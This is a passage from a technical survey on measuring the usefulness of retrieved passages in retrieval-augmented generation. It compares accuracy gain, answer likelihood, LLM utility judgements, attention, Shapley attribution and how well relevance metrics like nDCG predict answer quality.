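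Reading 50 passages separately can take less computation than reading them together, because a standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the input length. Salemi and Zamani tested this with a small T5 model on Natural Questions. Reading the passages separately with eRAG took 351 seconds, compared with 918 for answering from all 50 at once. Memory use fell from 75 GB to 4.9 GB, or to 1.5 GB when the model processed one passage at a time.

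Trappolini and colleagues reuse the distracting effect to measure utility without writing any answers. A passage's utility is the probability that the generator does not abstain, counted as positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't. This score still relies on a relevance label, because someone must first decide whether the passage contains the answer.

### Right answers for unrelated reasons

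Accuracy gain and eRAG both score a passage by the answer the generator gives with it, even if that answer is a guess. Suppose a generator with no relevant knowledge must judge whether a claim is true, and it wrongly guesses "true" without a passage. If each of 20 irrelevant passages has an independent 5% chance of changing the guess to "false", the chance that at least one counts as useful is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

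A passage can also help by fixing a formatting problem. In experiments by Mazuryk and colleagues, random passages stopped Llama 3 from writing placeholders, so they would count as useful under either measure.

One remedy is to check whether the passage supports the answer. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) predicts usefulness from the generator's accuracy and from how strongly a passage entails the answer. A strict version of this check would remove most lucky passages but also some useful ones. For example, a generator asked which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace may need a biography that gives only the birthplace, even though the biography does not entail the river's name.

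### How probable the passage makes the answer

Accuracy does not register a change too small to alter the answer. Answer likelihood does, because it measures the probability that the generator assigns to the reference answer after reading the passage:

$$P(a_q\mid q,p)=\prod_{t}P(a_{q,t}\mid a_{q,<t},\,q,\,p)$$

Here $a_{q,t}$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $a_{q,<t}$ is the tokens before it. A program feeds the reference answer to the generator and reads off the probability of each token, so the generator does not write any text. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used this signal with a GPT-3 model available only through an API. The method therefore works without access to a model's weights, provided that the API returns token probabilities.

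*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) scores a passage by subtracting the probability of the answer without the passage from its probability with the passage. Suppose a generator gives "16" a probability of 0.20 for the tablespoon question with no passage, 0.90 with a conversion table, and 0.05 with a recipe that mentions 8 tablespoons. The table then scores +0.70 and the recipe −0.15, whereas raw likelihood would give both a positive score.

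Multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look improbable. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.12. *InfoGain-RAG* therefore averages probabilities over neighbouring tokens and gives the first few tokens extra weight. With Qwen2.5-7B and questions from TriviaQA, adding the passage raised this score by more than 0.5 for about 70,000 question–passage pairs, lowered it by more than 0.2 for 150,000, and changed it by less than 0.05 for 1.2 million. A change near zero can mean that the passage contains nothing helpful or that the generator could already answer correctly without it. The answer's probability without the passage helps to separate the two cases, because it is high only in the second.

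A passage can raise the likelihood of the right answer without improving the model's output. If a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.30 but a wrong answer still has 0.60, the user will probably see the wrong one. Likelihood also favours passages that share the reference answer's wording. For long answers, the probability may hardly change from one passage to another, as Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) note in *Atlas*, a study of training a retriever and a language model together.

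*Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out another limitation, the dependence on reference answers. A live system has no reference answer, but it can have the generator write a draft from the retrieved passages and measure the likelihood of that draft instead. If the draft is wrong, the passages that support the error will tend to score highest. *CAR* (2026) also avoids reference answers. It measures how much a passage changes the consistency of repeated answers, but a misleading passage can make a generator consistently wrong.

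### Asking the model which passages help

Developers can also ask a language model which passages are useful. This method uses only a prompt, with no formula, and the model returns either a subset of the passages or a ranking. Judging the whole list takes one run, whereas comparing every pair among ten passages takes 45.

*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell usefulness from relevance. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, received ten passages per question. These included the human gold passages, passages altered to give a false answer, and passages on the subject that lacked the answer. One prompt asked for the relevant passages and another for the useful ones. The table compares how well each prompt found the gold passages. F1 combines the precision and recall of the selected passages.

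| Dataset | Precision, "relevant" (%) | Precision, "useful" (%) | F1, "relevant" (%) | F1, "useful" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.7 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 64.1 |
| HotpotQA | 70.0 | 76.8 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| MS MARCO | 32.8 | 36.8 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

They concluded that models can make the distinction, but the difference is large only on Natural Questions. For that dataset, they had made the false passages by replacing the answer with another name, date or place, sometimes of the wrong kind. For example, the law that let British tenants buy their council homes became the "Housing Act Gibraltar". ChatGPT could reject such a passage because it made no sense. For MS MARCO, a language model wrote fluent false passages, and asking for useful passages no longer improved F1. In this comparison, they also counted human gold passages as useful without checking whether those passages improved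 an answer. In a separate test, however, models answered better from passages selected as useful than from passages selected as relevant.

The way a model was asked to judge passages made a large difference. When Vicuna-7B, a small open model, judged one passage at a time on Natural Questions, it accepted almost every passage, so it found all the gold passages but its precision was only 13%. When a model judged a whole list at once, the result depended on the gold passage's position, so Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues proposed shuffling the list several times and taking a vote. ChatGPT judged passages better, both singly and in lists, when it wrote an answer first.

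A newer approach scores passages by whether the generator cites them while it answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) object that eRAG tests each passage outside the prompt in which the generator will use it. They have the generator reason step by step over the full list and cite its sources. In the simplest version, which takes one run, a cited passage scores 1 and an uncited one scores 0, and the score falls if the generator's output states that the evidence is insufficient.

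A generator may cite a passage in order to dismiss it, so a citation does not always mean the passage was useful. When Saleminezhad and colleagues also asked for each passage's role, the generators labelled 84.4% of the cited passages as supporting the answer and 12.4% as background or irrelevant. Because the generators produced these labels themselves, even a supporting label may not reflect what they used.

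### Reading the attention weights

Attention weights offer a signal that needs neither a reference answer nor an extra prompt. While a model generates an answer, each token $n$ in a passage receives a weight $\alpha_n$ and contributes a vector $v_n$. Izacard and colleagues multiply the weight by the vector's length, because a token with a high weight but a short vector adds little to the output. They then average over the passage's tokens and over all the model's attention heads $h$ and layers $\ell$:

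$$A(p)=\operatorname*{mean}_{n\in p,\;h,\;\ell}\ \alpha_n^{(h,\ell)}\,\lVert v_n^{(h,\ell)}\rVert$$

Attention measures how strongly a passage influences the computation, not whether the influence is good. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B assigned far more attention to hard distractors than to harmless filler, so a ranking by attention could put the most harmful passage first.

### Sharing credit among several passages

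Scores for single passages cannot show that two passages repeat each other. Suppose a user asks which five islands the (invented) Halden ferry serves, and the generator knows nothing about it. Passage A is a timetable that lists three of the islands, B is a copy of that timetable on another website, and C is a news report that names the other two. Let $v(S)$ be the share of the five islands that the generator names after reading the set $S$:

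| Passages in the prompt | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out measures how much the value falls when one passage is missing from the full set $D$:

$$\text{LOO}(p)=v(D)-v(D\setminus\{p\})$$

It needs one run with all $k$ passages and $k$ more with one removed each time, as *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on cheaper approximations, explains. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could join the set:

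$$\phi(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{p\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{p\})-v(S)\big]$$

Passage A contributes 0.6 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.3. Passage C contributes 0.4 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

| Passage | Score alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
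|---|---|---|---|
| A (timetable) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B (copy) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C (news report) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the generator receives only two passages, ranking by single-passage score selects A and B, and the generator names three islands. Ranking by Shapley value selects C and one copy of the timetable, and the generator names all five. Leave-one-out also ranks C first, but it gives both copies a score of 0, the same as a passage about a different ferry.

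Choosing the passages with the highest Shapley values does not always give the best set either. If the timetable listed four islands and the news report only one, A and B would each get 0.4 and C would get 0.2, so the two copies would again rank highest. Each passage has a fixed score, which does not depend on which passages the system has already chosen.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested these methods on real questions with ten passages each, or 1,024 possible sets per question. Their $v(S)$ is the log-likelihood of the response the generator originally wrote from all ten passages, so it shows which passages produced that response, whether or not it was correct. To measure usefulness, $v$ has to score the reference answer instead, as it does in the leave-one-out version by Izacard and colleagues.

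For each of 100 queries from Natural Questions, Nematov and colleagues removed every possible pair of passages in turn to find the pair that mattered most to Mistral-7B's response. On average, the two passages ranked highest by leave-one-out included 57% of that pair, compared with 80% for exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets of passages, reached 75% with 32 sets and 79% with 100, so approximation works well for ten passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are feasible only for small numbers of documents.

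Nematov and colleagues ran tests with invented facts. When they used two passages with the same information, whichever came first in the prompt got more credit, even after they swapped the two. Another test used a question about the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet. One passage named the actor, Lyra Vael, and another gave Vael's salary. Every method gave most of the credit to the salary passage, probably because the generator could guess from that passage alone that Vael was the most popular actor, and so answer correctly without evidence for the guess.

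*Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* describes a way to account for such links with less computation. It uses the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model to find the order in which a solution uses the passages, and GPT-4o then rates each passage from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings, so the method does not need to try every set of passages. However, the ratings are again a model's judgement and do not measure a passage's effect on an answer.

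### How well do the cheaper signals match measured usefulness?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues built SpecUBench, a benchmark for comparing several of these signals with the accuracy gain. It contains about 39,800 questions from six datasets, with 20 retrieved passages for each. They labelled every passage by its accuracy gain for each of four generators, which takes 21 answers per question and more than 800,000 answers per generator. They then ranked the passages by each signal and computed nDCG@5, counting the useful passages as positives and leaving out questions that had none.

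This test uses the likelihood of a draft answer written from all 20 passages, not the likelihood of the reference answer. The last column gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it answers from the top five passages.

| Ranking signal | nDCG@5, Llama 3.1-8B | nDCG@5, Qwen3-8B | nDCG@5, Qwen3-32B | Answer accuracy, Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial retrieval | 52.29 | 52.11 | 51.19 | 58.05 |
| Attention weights | 38.24 | 44.50 | – | 55.75 |
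| Likelihood of the draft answer | 61.28 | 63.80 | 62.71 | 58.63 |
| Stated judgement, no draft | 58.89 | 63.77 | 63.22 | – |
| Stated judgement with a draft | 60.44 | 64.57 | 64.00 | 60.81 |

Ranking passages by attention did worse than leaving them in their retrieved order. Likelihood and stated judgement with a draft differed by only about a point, and likelihood was ahead for Llama. But stated judgement takes much less compute, because it needs one run for the draft and one for the ranking, while likelihood needs one for the draft and 20 to score the passages.

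The results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, likelihood scored 81.27 and stated judgement 79.53. On MS MARCO, likelihood scored 52.44, below the initial retrieval's 55.32, while stated judgement scored 60.02. Zhang, Bi and colleagues suggest that likelihood depends more on the quality of the draft, which tends to be better on TriviaQA because its questions are easier.

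An nDCG of 64.57 leaves considerable room for improvement, but some of the shortfall may come from the labels. A passage that turned a wrong guess into a right one is labeled useful, and one that helps only in combination with another is labeled useless. The second problem matters most for HotpotQA and 2WikiQA, whose questions often take several steps to answer. The scores also don't reflect that the related methods that select a set of passages instead of ranking them tended to select some even when none was useful.

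Ranking quality improved much more than answer accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, stated judgement with a draft raised nDCG@5 by 12.5 points over the initial retrieval but accuracy by only 2.8 points. Likelihood raised nDCG@5 by 11.7 points and accuracy by 0.6. The gap arises partly because the accuracy figures include questions that the generator could already answer and questions for which no passage helped. The generator also reads the five passages together, whereas the labels are based on the effect of each passage alone.

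## How well do relevance scores predict the quality of the answer?

Developers usually compare rerankers by nDCG, which needs only stored labels, and expect the higher-scoring reranker to lead to better answers. Published correlations between relevance scores and answer quality range from about zero to 0.9, partly because the studies used different labels and generators and compared different things.

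### Comparing questions or comparing systems

A per-question correlation pairs the ranking score for each question with the score of its answer. A per-system correlation averages both scores over all questions for each system, then correlates the averages across systems, such as the same retriever with three different rerankers. A developer choosing a reranker needs the per-system correlation.

The per-system correlation can be high even when the per-question one is low, because averaging over questions reduces noise. Suppose a better reranker raises answer scores by 2 points on average, but the difference on any one question varies with a standard deviation of 20 points for unrelated reasons, such as the wording of the answer. The gain is too small to detect on one question. Over 1,000 questions, the noise in the average shrinks to $20/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.6 points, and the gain is easy to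 detect. Over 19 questions, the noise is 4.6 points, more than twice the gain.

The studies use three correlation coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

### Low correlations in 2024

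Salemi and Zamani reported some of the lowest per-question correlations when they introduced eRAG, which scores each passage by how well a generator answers with that passage alone. Their generator, T5-small, has 60 million parameters and read 50 passages per question. They computed nDCG from four kinds of labels and compared it with the answer scores. The ranges below cover two retrievers and up to five datasets.

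| Source of the labels | Kendall's τ between nDCG and answer score |
|---|---|
| Human labels from KILT, a set of Wikipedia-based tasks | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Relevance judgements by Mistral 7B | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| eRAG score | 0.40 to 0.64 |

The human labels predicted answer quality poorly partly because they were coarse. KILT marks whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage from a marked page as relevant, including those without the answer. Labeling passages by whether they contained the answer string gave much higher correlations on all three question-answering datasets. On HotpotQA with BM25, τ rose from 0.02 to 0.37. These are still relevance labels of a kind, since they don't depend on the generator, so the near-zero correlations reflect KILT's page labels more than relevance in general.

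The set-up also suited eRAG because T5-small encoded each passage separately and combined the results only when it generated the answer, much as eRAG tests each passage alone. The correlation was consistently a little higher with this design than with a generator that received all the passages in one prompt. All correlations fell as the number of passages grew. Current systems pass fewer passages to far larger models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

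### A metric designed to predict answers

Trappolini and colleagues designed a replacement for nDCG called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). It uses their utility score, the probability that a generator doesn't abstain, counted as negative for a passage without the answer:

$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\big(\bar{u}^{+}+\gamma\,\bar{u}^{-}\big)$$

Here $\bar{u}^{+}$ is the average utility of the passages in the prompt after setting negative values to 0, $\bar{u}^{-}$ is the average after setting positive values to 0, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The weight $\gamma$ is 1/3, so a distractor counts a third as much as a relevant passage of the same strength.

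Suppose a prompt has one relevant passage of utility 0.9 and four distractors. If each distractor has utility −0.1, UDCG is $\sigma(0.18-0.027)$, or 0.54. If each has −0.9, UDCG is $\sigma(0.18-0.24)$, or 0.49. nDCG is the same in both cases. A trained version of UDCG learns separate weights for each position in the prompt, for a total of ten weights with five passages.

To test the metric, Trappolini and colleagues made ten prompts for each question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25. They ranked them by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and compared this order with each metric's ranking. Each comparison uses a single question, so an easy question can't raise both scores at once, as it can in the eRAG experiment. The averages below cover six generators and five datasets.

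| Metric | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.18 |
| nDCG with relevance labels | 0.54 |
| Share of the five passages that are relevant | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |
| UDCG, trained version | 0.64 |

The paper reports an average gain of 36% over nDCG, but its detailed results average 18%. Gains near 36% occur for only some generators, such as Qwen 7B, whose correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.59. Counting the relevant passages, with no utility score or discount for position, raises the correlation from 0.54 to 0.58, which is about a third of the average gain.

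eRAG ranked below nDCG, which reverses the result from 2024. Trappolini and colleagues suggest that eRAG did badly because it ignores distractors and because they computed it with ROUGE-L, a crude measure of word overlap. Their scoring rule probably mattered too. They counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage, and half the prompts had none, so in those cases the relevance label alone ruled out a correct answer. That label is an input to nDCG and UDCG but not to eRAG. In an ordinary system, where the generator may answer from memory, nDCG would probably predict answer quality less well than its 0.54 here.

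They also measured how much a perfect ranking would improve answers if it used utility instead of relevance. They selected the best five of 25 passages per question by each kind of label. Selecting by utility raised the share of correct answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the generator. The share of wrong answers fell by 4.6 to 7.3 points, for example from 9.5% to 3.0% for Llama 70B, because the generator abstained more often when the remaining passages were less misleading. For a system that is allowed to abstain, selecting by good relevance labels already yields most of the correct answers, and the main benefit of utility labels is fewer wrong ones.

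### Rerankers compared on the same questions

Unlike those two experiments, *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rerankers, using 2,724 questions from Natural Questions. BM25 supplied five candidate passages per question, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from either one passage or all five. The ordinary methods included BGE, which compares stored vectors, and a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO labels. Two others used a language model without further training, one by prompting it to judge relevance with yes or no, and the other by measuring how probable the question was given the passage (query likelihood). The last two rows show the paper's own method, which can also remove passages.

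| Method | nDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | nDCG, five passages | F1, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.0519 | 0.1761 | 0.0816 | 0.2298 |
| Yes/no prompt | 0.0542 | 0.1910 | 0.0826 | 0.2314 |
| Query likelihood | 0.0591 | 0.1898 | 0.0845 | 0.2329 |
| BGE | 0.0904 | 0.2172 | 0.0996 | 0.2312 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.0918 | 0.2208 | 0.1008 | 0.2295 |
| Pruning, threshold 0 | 0.0716 | 0.2400 | 0.0841 | 0.2535 |
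| Pruning, threshold 0.05 | 0.0417 | 0.2610 | 0.0464 | 0.2675 |

Song and colleagues conclude that relevance predicts answer quality poorly, but this conclusion depends on including their own two pruning results. With one passage, the Spearman correlation between nDCG and F1 is 0.9 across the five ordinary methods and falls to 0.11 when the two pruning results are added.

With five passages, the correlation is −0.3 for the ordinary methods and −0.5 for all seven methods. The ordinary methods must fill five places from five candidates, so they can change only the order in which the generator reads the passages, and their F1 scores lie within 0.0034 of each other. Their negative correlation therefore comes from tiny effects of order and gives no evidence about choosing passages.

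The nDCG values are also very low. With one passage, BM25's score of 0.0519 means that the passage it ranked first had a relevance label for only about 5% of questions. The labels come from BEIR, a retrieval benchmark with its own passage collection, but the system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages released with FlashRAG, a software toolkit for RAG research. Song and colleagues don't explain how they matched the labels to these passages. Many passages that contain the answer probably have no label, so the close agreement between nDCG and F1 across the ordinary rerankers is more notable.

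### Why pruning breaks the pattern

Their method, information gain pruning, scores a passage by how much it reduces the generator's uncertainty. The generator writes up to 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. At each step $t$, the method takes the $K=128$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities $p_{t,v}$ to sum to one, and computes their entropy $H_t$, which is high when the probability is spread widely. The average over the $T$ tokens written is the uncertainty $U$:

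$$H_t=-\sum_{v=1}^{K}p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v},\qquad U=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t}{\log K}$$

A step with one certain token scores 0, a step with two equally likely tokens scores $\log 2/\log 128$, or 0.14, and a step with all 128 equally likely scores 1. The information gain of passage $p$ is the drop in uncertainty when the generator reads it:

$$IG(p)=U(q)-U(q,p)$$

The system sorts the passages by this gain and discards those below a threshold. It needs no relevance labels or reference answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a misleading passage can also make a generator more certain.

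Ranking passages by the signal worked less well than ranking them by relevance. The following averages cover five datasets, with BM25 candidates and one passage in the prompt.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 |
| Information gain, no pruning | 0.249 |
| BGE | 0.264 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.274 |
| Information gain, threshold 0 | 0.282 |
| Information gain, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 |

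Without pruning, the signal taken from the generator does worse than both relevance-trained models. It also does worse than them when the candidates come from Contriever, a dense retriever. It beats relevance only when the system can discard passages, and because the prompt holds only one passage, discarding leaves some questions with none.

The prompt lengths show how often this happened. On Natural Questions, an ordinary prompt had 215.6 tokens with one passage and 835.2 with five, so each passage added about 155 tokens and a prompt with none would have about 61. With a threshold of 0.05, the average prompt had 103.8 tokens, which implies that about 72% of questions received no passage. The same calculation gives 78% on TriviaQA and 49% on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

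This explains why nDCG was very low while F1 was high. An empty prompt has an nDCG of zero, even if the generator can produce the answer from memory. The instruction to use only the supplied documents may also have made Qwen less likely to give a memorized answer when the one passage was unhelpful.

Song and colleagues didn't test answering every question without retrieval, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes simply from leaving passages out. Some of it seems to come from leaving them out selectively. F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.05 and fell as higher thresholds removed more passages, so the passages kept at 0.05 must have helped. The experiment mainly measures the value of deciding when to retrieve. An ordinary reranker doesn't make that decision, and nDCG doesn't assess it.

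With five places, pruning raised average F1 by 12% with BM25 and 20% with Contriever, and shortened the final prompt by 76% and 79%, respectively. These reductions don't account for the six extra runs per question needed to compute the signal for five candidates.

### Answers that need many facts

A short factual answer often needs only one good passage, but a report must combine facts from many. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of task in *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*, a different paper from Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Relevance*. They measured answers by nugget coverage. A nugget is a single fact that a complete answer should contain, and it counted only if the answer also cited a document containing it.

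They scored rankings by relevance nDCG and by measures based on the same nuggets. Their main nugget measure, α-nDCG, gives less credit for facts that higher-ranked documents already contain. It replaces a document's grade with

$$g_i=\sum_{n}J_i(n)\,(1-\alpha)^{c_i(n)}$$

where $J_i(n)$ is 1 if document $i$ contains nugget $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i(n)$ is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain it. With $\alpha=0.5$, a common choice, each repetition halves the credit. Take the invented Halden ferry again, with a timetable that lists three of its five islands, a copy of that timetable, and a news report that names the other two. Suppose all three passages carry the same relevance label.

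| Top two passages | Relevance nDCG@2 | α-nDCG@2 | Islands covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, copy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3 of 5 |
| Timetable, news report | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |

Samuel and colleagues built 15 retrieval stacks by using each of five first-stage retrievers alone, with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, and with Rank1-7B, a reasoning reranker. The rerankers rescored the top 100 documents. Four pipelines, all using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then wrote the answers. The first searched with only the original query, the second added two queries of its own, and the third wrote ten queries and took five documents from each. The fourth, which was iterative, read results, looked for gaps and searched again. All four pipelines wrote long reports on 19 topics from news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and all but the iterative one also answered 55 short queries.

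| Task and ranking measure | One query | Three queries | Ten queries | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, per topic, relevance nDCG | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Reports, per topic, α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Reports, per system, relevance nDCG | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reports, per system, α-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Short queries, per topic, relevance nDCG | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 | – |
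| Short queries, per topic, α-nDCG | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | – |
| Short queries, per system, relevance nDCG | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 | – |
| Short queries, per system, α-nDCG | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 | – |

For a single report topic, relevance nDCG barely predicts the report's coverage, while α-nDCG predicts it moderately well. Some of this advantage arises because the same nuggets define both α-nDCG and the report's score. On short queries, where one document is often enough, relevance nDCG predicts answer quality nearly as well as α-nDCG.

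Across systems, relevance nDCG with one query correlates with report coverage at 0.85, slightly above α-nDCG. The per-topic correlation is 0.14, so a study that reported only one of the two figures could make relevance seem either useless or nearly sufficient for choosing a system. The per-topic figures also pool all topics and stacks, so they partly reflect differences in topic difficulty, not only the effect of a better ranking on a given topic.

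Each per-system correlation uses only 15 points, so the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0 to 0.8. The stacks also share components, so they provide less information than 15 independent systems would.

### Why repeated searching weakens the link

A pipeline that writes its own queries can compensate for a weak retriever. If BM25 misses a document that shares too few words with the request, a reworded query may find it. With BM25 and no reranker, report coverage was 45% for one query, 49% for the iterative pipeline and 57% for ten queries. Better first stages had less to gain from the extra searches, so the differences between stacks shrank. Across all 15 stacks, coverage ranged from 45% to 61% with one query, but only from 49% to 57% with the iterative pipeline.

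The ranking scores also come from a different search than the ones these pipelines run. Samuel and colleagues computed nDCG outside the pipelines, on the ranking for the original request. A pipeline that writes ten queries reads the top five documents for each, and those lists may be good or bad regardless of the ranking for the original request.

Relevance scores predict report quality less well in the iterative pipeline, which also averaged slightly lower coverage than the pipeline with one query (54% against 56%). Its results depend more on how well Llama writes queries for the particular retriever, and a better reranker can't improve those queries.

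The link can even reverse when the generator already knows the subject. Samuel and colleagues also tested ten video retrieval stacks on articles about major events from 2015 to 2023, which the generator had almost certainly met in training. Stacks with higher relevance nDCG produced more accurate articles (a correlation of 0.65) but covered slightly fewer of the expected facts (−0.68). Coverage varied little, from 87% to 91%, and Samuel and colleagues suggest that the retrieved videos served mainly to check what the model remembered.

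### Better rankings without better answers

High per-system correlations don't imply that adding a reranker improves answers. Samuel and colleagues ran every first stage with and without each reranker, so their results allow a direct check. The table shows averages over the five first stages for the pipeline with one query.

| Reranker | Relevance nDCG, reports | Coverage, reports (%) | Relevance nDCG, short queries | Coverage, short queries (%) |
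|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 53.2 | 0.47 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.44 | 57.5 | 0.56 | 55.2 |
| Rank1-7B | 0.40 | 56.4 | 0.52 | 56.3 |

Both rerankers improved the ranking on both tasks, but coverage improved only on the reports. On short queries, adding a reranker raised nDCG for all five first stages, yet across the three pipelines coverage fell in 20 of 30 comparisons and rose in nine. On the reports, the effect varied with the combination of first stage and reranker. Adding Rank1 to BM25 increased coverage in all four pipelines, but adding the Qwen reranker to Qwen's own embedding model lowered it in all four, even though nDCG rose from 0.39 to 0.47. With only 19 or 55 topics, many of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the short-query results show no sign of a general benefit.

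The correlation of 0.69 for the same pipeline on short queries comes almost entirely from the three stacks that start with BM25, which have both the worst rankings and the lowest coverage. Without them, it drops to about −0.1, while the correlation for the reports only falls from 0.85 to about 0.6. Relevance nDCG could therefore be used to identify a clearly inferior first stage on either task, but not to distinguish among the better stacks on short queries.

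The passage budget probably contributed to this. The single-query pipeline used the top 50 of 100 reranked documents, so a reranker could exclude only half of the pool. A reranker has more influence in a system that uses five passages.

*EncouRAGe* (Strich, Scharfenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested two rerankers on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Each reranker sorted pools of 10 to 100 documents and passed the top ten to Gemma 3 27B. Ranking scores rose in nearly every case, by a meaningful amount on HotpotQA and on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. Answer scores mostly stopped improving once the pool reached 30 documents, even where the ranking continued to improve. Reranking also made the system two to four times slower.

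Their comparison of two retrievers helps explain the plateau. Recall@10 measures how many of the labelled documents reach the top ten, whereas the ranking score also rises when they are placed higher. The ranking score for three datasets is the reciprocal of the first labelled document's position. For BioASQ, whose questions have several labelled documents, it is mean average precision.

| Dataset | Answer score, dense / BM25 | Ranking score, dense / BM25 | Recall@10, dense / BM25 |
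|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1 / 40.5 | 68.8 / 29.1 | 82.5 / 98.4 |
| FeTaQA (tables) | 49.8 / 39.0 | 87.5 / 18.6 | 92.7 / 68.5 |
| FinQA | 47.8 / 50.8 | 45.6 / 45.5 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 47.2 / 44.3 | 42.1 / 26.7 | 50.1 / 44.3 |

On every dataset, the retriever with the higher recall gave the better answers. On HotpotQA, that retriever was BM25, which had the lower ranking score because it found more of the labelled documents but placed them lower. Gemma read all ten documents either way, so their order mattered little. A relevance measure that covers only the passages the generator reads, and weights them equally, would have predicted these results better than one that gives more weight to the top ranks.

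On some datasets, a reranker also has little room to improve the answers. On FeTaQA, Gemma scored 49.4 with the labelled document alone and 49.8 with ordinary dense retrieval. Strich and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from reranking there to rerankers that weren't trained on tables, but even a better reranker was unlikely to raise the score much. FinQA had far more room for improvement, with scores of 47.8 for ordinary retrieval and 72.9 for the labelled document.

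When a question needs several facts, finding one of them is a poor guide to whether a search has found them all. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the evidence behind 2,255 questions, each needing two to four facts. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%. The team then had several generators answer 50 of the questions from different numbers of chunks.

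| Chunks in the prompt | Questions with all facts retrieved (%) | GPT-5 accuracy (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 24 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 36 |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 56 |
| 200 | 90 | 78 | 68 |

GPT-5 answered most questions correctly even when the evidence was usually incomplete, perhaps from memory or by inferring the answer from partial evidence. Sonnet 4.5 depended much more on the retrieved chunks. As the number of chunks increased from 4 to 200, Sonnet's accuracy rose by 44 points and GPT-5's by 20. Both models received the same chunks, so any relevance measure would give the two systems the same score.

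## Do human-labelled passages serve a model as well as passages chosen for that model?

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained very different amounts from the same chunks, so one set of relevance labels may not suit every generator. Zhang, Bi and colleagues tested this by comparing human gold passages with passages chosen for each of four generators. The generators nearly always answered better with the passages chosen for them. However, part of this improvement comes from leaving passages out, and the whole improvement depends on knowing the right answers in advance.

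### Four generators and two pools

The generators were Llama 3.1-8B and the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They answered 2,837 questions from Natural Questions, 5,359 from TriviaQA and 3,199 from MS MARCO. These are single-hop questions, which one good passage is normally enough to answer. MS MARCO's reference answers are full sentences, so the researchers kept only its factual questions and had Qwen3-32B extract a short answer from each sentence.

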